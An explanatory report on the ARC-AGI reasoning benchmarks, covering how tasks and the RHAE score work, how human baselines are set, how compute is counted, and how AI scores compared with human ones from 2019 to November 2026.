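# Returns to Compute and the Time to Human-Level Scores on ARC-AGI and Similar Reasoning Tests

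## What novel-rule tasks are and how compute is counted

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of reasoning tests for people and AI systems. The tests consist of novel-rule tasks, in which the solver must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or from interaction. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first test in November 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series. A model takes the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, through a harness, the software that gives the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

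### A task in detail

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a task with three example pairs, each with a two-by-two input grid and a two-by-two output grid. In the first pair, the input has colour 1 in the top left cell and blanks elsewhere, and the output has colour 1 in all four cells. In the second pair, a single cell of colour 4 becomes four, and in the third the same happens with colour 6. The final input has one cell of colour 8 at the bottom right and no output. The task doesn't state the rule, so the solver has to infer from the examples that the coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, and answer with four cells of colour 8.

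Most tasks are larger. Grids can reach 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an average of 3.3 example pairs per task and a median grid of 9 by 10 cells. In one example of a harder task, from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver must crop the picture to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that has its shape. People see the grids as coloured squares on a screen, but the underlying file stores them as lists of whole numbers.

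The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and then fill it in. Every cell must be correct, so a 30-by-30 answer with 899 of its 900 cells right counts as a failure. A task with two test inputs counts as solved only if both answers are right. Chollet originally gave solvers three attempts per test input, to allow for slight ambiguities and slips in entering an answer. Solvers now get two, as ARC Prize (2025) explained when it launched the second version. Blind guessing has almost no chance of success, because a 9-by-10 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^90 ways, even if the solver already knows the output's dimensions.

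### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet designed the tasks to fit a definition of intelligence. His argument starts with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. The same skill in a chess program isn't such evidence, because it may come from the ingenuity of the programmers. In Chollet's word, developers can "buy" skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

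Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for its starting knowledge (priors), its practice (experience), and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He wanted a definition from which a test could be built, and does not present this as the only valid one.

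The test's main features follow from this definition. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience. To put people and machines on a similar footing, tasks draw only on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions that humans seem to have from birth: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small quantities can be counted and compared, and shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. Tasks exclude language, arrows and cultural symbols. The tasks used for scoring must also be new to the system's developers, because otherwise a programmer could solve them and write the answers into the system. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how well solvers can reuse the rules they infer, applies the definition to a single task by treating the example pairs as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

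Chollet's main measure counts knowledge and practice against a system, and he mentions computation, time and energy only as further efficiencies that a comparison might take into account. The score alone does not distinguish a program that reads three examples and then searches for a week from a person who reads the same examples and answers within a minute, because the program has had no more experience of the task.

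*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. One way to check is to follow Chollet's own guidelines, under which a benchmark's makers should show statistically that success on it correlates with success on real-world tasks.

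### Three versions

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, uses static grids, and most of its tasks require only a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". That simplicity left the test open to brute-force computing. Chollet and colleagues pooled the entries to a 2020 competition and found that 49% of the hidden tasks were solved by at least one team, mostly through program search, in which a computer tries combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduces all the examples.

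ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder to find by search. Its designers dropped the tasks that the 2020 entrants had solved and wrote new ones that combine rules. Some tasks apply several rules at once, as in the cropping and resizing example. Others proceed in steps, so each object's position depends on where the previous one landed. A rule may also vary with context, for instance when the colour of a shape's outline decides whether it goes to the left or the right. Some tasks define their own symbols, such as a number of holes that stands for a colour. Combining rules makes search harder because the number of possible programs multiplies with each step. A library of 100 operations gives 100 one-step programs to try, but a million three-step programs.

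ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, called environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, on which the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Players get no instructions or stated goal, and AI models learn from the standard prompt only that this is a game and that the aim is to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes one preview game, ls20, in which the player steers around a map and must bring a symbol to another object after putting it through several transformations to make it match. New players have to work out these rules by moving around.

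Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. The designers set a threshold that random play should beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but it beats the first level of ls20 once in 355. They also checked that the games differ from one another, treating two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

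ARC-AGI-3 changed the scoring as well as the format. The first two versions report the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3 uses Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number a human needs, so a percentage point on version 3 measures something different from a percentage point on version 2. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so the score again does not measure computing power.

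### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A task whose answer is on the internet no longer tests whether a solver can find an unfamiliar rule. ARC Prize therefore publishes some tasks for practice and development and withholds the rest in a semi-private set and a private set. It uses the semi-private set to verify commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, so it must send the tasks to an outside company for each test. The set is called semi-private because some leakage is possible over time, even though ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize uses the private set to decide its annual competition, where entries run offline on the competition's own machines.

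| Version | Public tasks | Semi-private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 (added in 2024) | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 environments | 55 environments | 55 environments |

Scores from different sets are not always comparable, so comparisons are safest within a single version and set. On ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks are easier than the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers used tests on people to match the difficulty of the three evaluation sets to within about one percentage point. The foundation's documents conflict on ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, while the ARC Prize testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Outsiders cannot easily check which is right,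 because ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the 25 public games, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes.

### Counting compute

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures the amount of work, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.

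Training compute is the total number of operations used to build a model. It covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large quantities of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Inference compute is the number of operations the model uses to solve a task. A language model produces its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Each token takes a broadly similar amount of work, so ten times as much written reasoning takes roughly ten times as much inference compute. Making many attempts and choosing among them also uses more inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares training compute to an employee's years of education and inference compute to the time the employee gets for each job.

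Some computation falls near the boundary between training and inference. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a laboratory can run a model at length as part of its training programme. Those operations count as training compute because they help build the next model. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on the examples of the task it is about to solve. This happens during solving, so it counts as inference compute.

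Companies seldom publish operation counts for a test run, so most comparisons use money. Cost per task is the amount spent running a system divided by the number of tasks attempted. ARC Prize has reported it beside every score since ARC-AGI-2 because, according to its *ARC-AGI-2* overview, cost is the measure most directly comparable between people and machines. Costs vary widely. Competition entries get a compute budget of $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which is about 42 cents each. GPT-6 Astra's run with ARC Prize's provider-neutral Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, though a game is a much longer task than a grid puzzle.

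Cost per task is an imperfect measure of inference compute. ARC Prize calculates it from retail prices per token, so if a company halves its prices, the cost per task halves with no change in the computation. It also excludes the cost of developing the model, except for any part recovered through the retail price. The testing policy limits the published range by capping a run at $10,000, about $83 a task on a 120-task set, although the Astra runs exceeded the cap, at $17,332 to $49,791.

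### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of score against compute or cost usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The marks might read $0.10, $1, $10 and $100, evenly spaced. Suppose that an imaginary system's scores form a straight line on such a chart:

| Cost per task | Score | Extra cost of the last 15 points |
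|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 20% | – |
| $1 | 35% | $0.90 |
| $10 | 50% | $9 |
| $100 | 65% | $90 |

Each 15-point gain on the line requires spending ten times as much per task. The score is 35 + 15 × log₁₀(cost), with the cost in dollars per task. The 15 is the returns slope, the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in compute or cost. Doubling the spending adds about 4.5 points at any starting score, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.30. Reaching 85% would cost about $2,150 per task.

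Small differences in slope therefore have a large effect on cost. If the slope were 30 and the score at $1 unchanged, 85% would cost about $46. With the original slope, it would still cost about $215 after a tenfold price cut. Forethought makes the same general point that lower prices shift the line left by a fixed distance, while a steeper line reduces the exponent.

In the table, each tenfold increase in cost adds 15 points to the score, whatever the score was before. This differs from a power law, in which each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies another by a fixed factor. A power law appears as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

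A line like this cannot continue indefinitely, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range, the points form an S-curve, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Forethought found that the curve was roughly straight between about 20% and 80% in experiments where a model tried each problem repeatedly. The imaginary line would reach 95% at $10,000 a task, but a real system whose curve had begun to flatten at 80% would cost more than that to reach the same score.

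## What counts as human level on each test

ARC-AGI-2 has two human scores in common use, 60% for an average person and 100% for a panel. The choice between them greatly changes any estimate of the compute needed to reach human level. At the hypothetical returns slope of 15 used above, a model scoring 60% would need about 460 times the spending to reach 100%, even if the slope stayed constant.

Researchers compare AI with people in four main ways. The average human score is the share of tasks that a typical test-taker solves. The human panel score is the share of tasks solved by at least a set number of people, usually two, so a task counts even if most people who tried it failed. An expert score is what an unusually able person gets working alone. ARC-AGI-3 uses the median number of actions players took to finish a level, which measures efficiency and excludes players who never finished.

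A panel that gets credit for a task whenever at least two members solve it can score far higher than its average member. Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of solving any given task, independently of one another. Their average score would be about 60%, but at least two of them would solve a given task 99.8% of the time. If each person's chance were only 30%, at least two would still succeed 85% of the time.

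### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues report that the first two people to try the original private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. These are the closest the test has to expert scores, but two people are too few to show how well experts in general would do. No official study measured ordinary people on the private tasks.

Early comparisons with ordinary people relied on the easier public tasks. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, cited an 85% baseline for crowd workers on the training tasks and noted that the harder public test set had no such baseline.

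In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested people on all 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks from either the training set or the evaluation set. On average, ten to twelve people tried each task. Participants had three attempts per task, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether their answer was right. Each participant earned $10, plus a $1 bonus for solving one randomly chosen task and describing the solution adequately.

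| Measure | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Solved by at least one person, three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

AI systems get two attempts, so the fairest human score to compare with theirs on the evaluation tasks is the two-attempt score of 60.2%. People had a slight advantage because LeGris and colleagues asked them to solve only the first test input of each task, but only 19 of the 400 evaluation tasks have more than one.

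Human scores are more uncertain because about a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues ran simulations that counted the missing tasks first as failures and then as successes, which gave scores from 52.4% to 65.4% for two attempts and 55.9% to 68.9% for three. They consider both ends unrealistic, since some people probably left because of technical trouble or boredom.

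A higher figure, about 77%, circulates as the average worker's score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, gives it as the share of public evaluation tasks that an average Mechanical Turk worker solves, citing ARC Prize and H-ARC. The H-ARC results don't support that description. Their three-attempt average for the training tasks is 76.2%, with a range of 73.3% to 77.2%, so figures of 75% to 77% fit the training set. On the evaluation set, the average is 64.2%, and the most generous treatment of dropouts raises it only to 68.9%. Using 77% as the human level for evaluation tasks sets it about 17 points above the two-attempt average.

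Even 60% may be too high for the hidden tasks, which are harder. But the workers had little financial reason to persist with a hard task. LeGris and colleagues describe their averages as typical of internet workers at that rate of pay, and expect the averages would change with different pay or a different population.

Individual scores also varied widely around the average. A third of the people given evaluation tasks solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none. LeGris and colleagues put more weight on competence, meaning whether people can solve a task at all. Of the 800 tasks, 790 had at least one solver, and more than 90% had at least three. Only about ten people tried each task, so someone outside the sample may be able to solve the remaining ten.

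### ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, ARC Prize ran its own study. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 90-minute sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room and received $115 to $150 for turning up, plus $5 for each task they solved. Their occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles were not clearly related to how well they did.

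The study's success rate depends on what one counts. Testers got 62% of 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs right, but those attempts include candidate tasks that the designers later rejected. For the final benchmark, Chollet and colleagues report that testers solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted. When the results are grouped by task, 75% of attempts succeeded.

The figure usually quoted for an average person is lower still, at 60%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives it as the average for "typical humans off the street". Vahdati and colleagues also give 60% for individual test-takers, and report that about 75% of people who attempt a given task solve it. The 60% is close to the 62% success rate over all candidate tasks but doesn't exactly match any of the published counts, so it is best read as a rounded estimate.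 The 75% shouldn't replace it as an average person's score on the hidden tasks, because the designers put tasks that most testers found easy into the public training set, and an average that includes those tasks will be higher than one for the evaluation sets alone.

The panel score is 100% because the designers kept a task in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each task, and a different pair could succeed each time, so no individual needed to solve them all.

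This method lets some very hard tasks through. If only one person in ten can solve a task and ten people try it, two or more will succeed about 26% of the time, so a designer who starts with many such tasks will keep about a quarter of them. The initial screen was also more lenient than the scoring of AI systems. A tester counted towards the required two after solving just one of a task's test inputs, whereas an AI must solve all of them. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test input.

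The pay scheme may have lowered the average. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so someone who got stuck could earn more by moving on than by persisting. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after a quick look counted as a failure. The recorded times suggest that quick skips weren't typical. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes and the median success 2.2, so people generally spent at least as long on the tasks they failed. But someone who gave up after three minutes might have found the answer in ten, and we can't tell from the study how often that happened.

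The choice of human baseline can change how close models appear to human level. Vahdati and colleagues list human performance as 100% on all three versions of ARC-AGI and calculate a gap of 46 points on ARC-AGI-2 for a model that scored 54.2%. The same model was about six points below the human average of 60%. They also attribute the 100% to an expert panel, although Chollet and colleagues drew their testers from the general public.

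### Who finishes an ARC-AGI-3 game

ARC Prize used a similar scheme for the interactive games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes testing 458 people from the general population in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before, and got the same information about the controls as an AI model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a larger total of 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

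ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people finished each one. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays and 145 complete solutions, and both totals match the sums of their columns. Individual attempts therefore succeeded 42.4% of the time.

One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solutions. Without it, the rate is 45%, the same as the unweighted average of the 25 games' rates. Rates vary widely between games. All ten players finished r11l, while only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, most players did not finish.

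Players who failed to finish a game often stopped late in it. Two players completed all nine levels of bp35, and the next eight best each completed at least six. Of the 11 people who played cd82, eight finished it and two got stuck after the second level. A completion rate doesn't distinguish someone who misses only the last level from someone who never gets past the first.

Many people also stopped well before they ran out of time. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that staff prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes. A small group of participants cycled rapidly through the games, abandoning difficult ones for easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misreading of the incentives. These participants could equally have been responding sensibly to the incentives,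 since a new game offered another chance to earn $5 and a hard one used up the session. The 42% therefore measures what people did under these conditions, and more of them might have finished if they had had stronger reasons to persist.

In an independent study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded paid online participants who talked through their reasoning as they played the same 25 games. The dataset contains 144 successful runs by 64 people. It confirms that people outside the foundation's test centre can finish every public game, but it can't show how many would, because it leaves out unsuccessful runs. The participants were also told to favour detailed commentary over speed, so their average of about 950 actions per run is a poor guide to normal efficiency.

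### How RHAE turns actions into a score

AI models on ARC-AGI-3 receive neither a completion rate nor a panel score. Their score is RHAE, which ARC Prize calculates level by level.

The calculation starts with a human baseline, *h*, which is the median number of actions used to complete a level, counting only first-time players who completed it. If the number of these players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values, so the player with the third-fewest actions sets the baseline when either four or five people complete the level.

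If the AI completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is:

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An uncompleted level scores zero. The official scorer squares the ratio and then caps the result at 1.15 (115%), according to *VISTA* (2026), which introduces a harness for these games. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

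Suppose that the human baseline for a level is 10 actions:

| AI actions | Multiple of human actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% |
| 20 | 2 | 25% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 115% (capped) |

The score follows a power law in the ratio, so halving the number of actions multiplies the score by four until it reaches the cap. A cut from 100 actions to 50 adds only three points, while a cut from 20 to 10 adds 75. If each version of a model needed half as many actions as the one before, starting at 100, the first four versions would score 1%, 4%, 16% and 64% on this level. A chart of these scores would show little progress at first and then a large jump, even though the model's efficiency had improved at a constant rate.

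*ARC-AGI-3* argues for the squaring because a plain ratio is too generous to inefficient play, giving half marks to a player who uses twice as many actions as a human. The method adapts a measure from robot navigation that gives credit both for reaching a destination and for taking a short path.

The level scores then combine into a game score. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on, because the early levels are tutorials that a player may pass by luck. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, and the last level alone is worth a third of the total:

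game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + 3 × *S*₃ + 4 × *S*₄ + 5 × *S*₅) / 15

Here *S*₁ is the score for level 1, and likewise for the others. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. A model that finishes four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The final RHAE is the average over all games.

The weights also keep scores low for a long time, because each level opens only when the player has finished the one before. A model that matches the human baseline on the first level of a five-level game, then gets stuck, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. If it completes the first three levels at human pace, it scores 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, less than the one that stopped after three. An RHAE of 25% therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model fails to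 solve the games or solves them all slowly.

ARC Prize also stops a model when it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, so the model in the table that needed 100 actions would score zero in the official tests. The paper calls the effect of this limit negligible because a level completed at five times the human count is worth only 4%. That is true for the level where the model is stopped, but the model also never plays the later levels, which carry more weight. If it would have been quick on those, it could lose much more.

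### The April 2026 revision

The current baseline and cap date from April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). At launch in March, the second-best player on each level set the baseline, and the score on each level was capped at 100%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, players couldn't work out the shortest route at the start, so a lucky early choice could produce an action count that nobody else could match by reasoning. A baseline close to the best performance made such luck important. Second, under the old cap, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%.

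The new baseline can considerably change the score on a single level. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player 30, an AI that took 60 would have scored 11% before the change and 25% after it. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point.

The new cap lets a high score on one level make up for a low score on another. Suppose a model earns the full 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes 25% more actions than the baseline on the last, for a score of 64% on that level. Its game score is 98%, compared with 88% under the old cap. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games that borrows the RHAE formula, points out that above-baseline efficiency can offset a slow level but never an unsolved one.

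A score of 100% requires an AI to finish every level of every game. ARC Prize says it also means the AI has matched or beaten the median human baseline on every level, but this hasn't been strictly true since the revision. In the same example, the model could use up to about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% overall.

Scores from before and after April 14 aren't directly comparable. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on training agents for these games, notes that ARC Prize republished 15 games that day and the human baselines for most of them changed. A difference between scores from before and after that date may come from the model, the games or the scoring rule.

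The revision may have changed little on the hardest levels. When two or three people complete a level, the middle-ranked player under ARC Prize's rule is still the one in second place. If only two of 14 people finished a game, for example, the "median human" on its last level is the second most efficient of the 14. In the public table, second place is the median on the final level of five games (bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15), and the final level carries the most weight.

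### What an ordinary player would score

At launch, ARC Prize compared humans at 100% with AI below 1%, but the human figure was a panel score for completion and the AI figure was an RHAE. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the time that humans and machines weren't on the same scale. After the revision, the pseudonymous forum writer momom2 made a harsher criticism in *momom2's shortform*, arguing that a baseline drawn only from successful players guarantees a high human score, while the squaring penalizes any performance below that baseline. Using the published charts and an AI model's help, momom2 estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

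The public table allows a rough check. For the five games with exactly ten players, it lists how many levels each player completed. Applying the weights to each count gives the highest score that player could have received on the game. These maximum scores average 74% for ar25, 46% for ft09, 44% for ka59, 100% for r11l and 71% for vc33, or 67% across the five games.

Real scores would be lower, because these ceilings assume that no player was slower than the baseline overall on the levels they completed, and by definition some were. These five games were also easier than usual. Players reached the end in 56% of attempts, compared with 42% for all 25 games. An average person's RHAE on the public games is therefore probably below 67%, in the lower or middle part of momom2's range. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is near that ceiling, although it comes from the semi-private games.

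The people who set the baseline also had no financial reason to use few actions. ARC Prize paid them for each game they finished, so they lost no money by moving around quickly to see what happened. The paper reports that some players restarted levels to improve their efficiency. For most, though, the action count was a by-product of trying to win. People paid to use few moves might set a tougher standard.

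## How the gap between AI and human scores has changed since 2019

In 2020, the best system on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 40 percentage points below the average human score of 60.2%. By November 2026, the best models scored about 38 points above it, and they had also passed the average human score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody has measured an average for ARC-AGI-3, so the comparisons there are rougher. They use both the 100% baseline, which comes from successful players, and momom2's estimate that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

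ARC Prize verifies some scores and gets others from its annual competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Developers also report results from their own runs, often on the public tasks, and ARC Prize leaves readers to check those. A self-reported 100% on public games is much weaker evidence than a verified 100% on hidden ones.

### ARC-AGI-1

Scores rose slowly for more than four years. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks. The best score was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold between those dates. Language models working alone did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The 2024 competition then raised the record to 55.5%.

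In December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, which reasons at length before it answers. o3-preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

| Date | System | Kind of score | Score | Average human score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | Competition | 20% | 60.2% | 40 below |
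| 2024 | MindsAI | Competition | 55.5% | 60.2% | 4.7 below |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, within the limit | Verified | 75.7% | 60.2% | 15.5 above |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 172 times the compute | Verified | 87.5% | 60.2% | 27.3 above |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Verified | 90.5% | 60.2% | 30.3 above |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Verified | 96% | 60.2% | 36 above |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 97.5% | 60.2% | 37.3 above |
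| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Verified | 98.5% | 60.2% | 38.3 above |

AI may have passed the average person slightly before o3-preview. The private tasks are harder than the public ones, on which people averaged 60.2%. If people's average on the private set is below 55.5%, the MindsAI entry had already beaten it. ARC Prize also noted in December 2024 that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set.

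The test can now measure almost no further progress. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each score 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*. They may all be failing the same one or two tasks, which could be ambiguous or faulty. Even a perfect score would put a model only 39.8 points above the average person.

### ARC-AGI-2

Before ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize expected that it might cut o3's score to under 30% even at high compute. The test proved harder than that. ARC Prize reported that at launch, on March 24, 2025, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits. The released version of o3 scored about 3%, but it was a different model from the one that had done so well in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that OpenAI did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI tasks and did not offer the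 same amount of inference compute with it.

| Date | Model | Verified score | Average human score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | 60% | 57 below |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 60% | 22.4 below |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 60% | 5.8 below |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 60% | 8.8 above |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 60% | 24.6 above |
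| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 60% | over 30 above |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 60% | 35.8 above |

The leading score rose by 30 points between December 2025 and February 2026, so the uncertainty about the average human score hardly affects the date when AI passed it. That date is February 2026 whether the average is taken as 60%, 66% (the share of final test inputs that people solved) or 75% (their success rate by task). However, GPT-6.2 was still 4.2 points short of the human panel score of 100% about 20 months after the test came out.

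Vahdati and colleagues, who surveyed results up to February 2026, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on AI's ability to combine rules. Two competition teams' scores fell further. MindsAI went from 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 to 12.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and the ARChitects went from 53.5% to 16.5%.

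That drop has since almost disappeared among the leading models. GPT-6.2 loses less than three points between the two tests. Weaker models still lose a lot. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scores 74% on the first test and 23.5% on the second. Vahdati and colleagues described a real pattern, but it was not a fixed limit on AI scores.

### ARC-AGI-3

The survey by Vahdati and colleagues gives 13% as the best AI result on ARC-AGI-3, although scores at launch were below 1%. The 13% is from StochasticGoose, a system that scored 12.58% on the 2025 preview version, which had only six games, so it isn't part of the same trend as the launch scores.

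When the full test launched in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%, in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the rise came in the eight weeks after July 9.

| Date (2026) | Model | Verified score | Gap to the 100% baseline (points) | Gap to an average person's estimated 40–80% (points) |
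|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 99.6 below | 40 to 80 below |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6, revised score | 0.5% | 99.5 below | 40 to 80 below |
| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 98.5 below | 39 to 79 below |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 92.2 below | 32 to 72 below |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 69.8 below | 10 to 50 below |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 37.3 below | 17 below to 23 above |

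The squaring in RHAE makes this rise look more sudden than it was. A model that finished every level and always needed the same multiple of the human number of actions would score 7.8% if that multiple were about 3.6, 30.2% if it were 1.8 and 62.7% if it were 1.3. Under this simplification, the near-fourfold rise in July corresponds to halving the number of actions.

Real scores also depend on how many levels a model finishes, and that number rose too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. AI models had still solved only six of the 25 public games by then.

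In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. Astra scored 99.9% sooner than that, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's result, though with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That figure must come from runs with this harness, because a model that efficient would have scored far above the 62.7% Astra got without it.

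### Results from October and November 2026

Several companies now have models near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists these results, among others:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| October 17 | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| October 19 | Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
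| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

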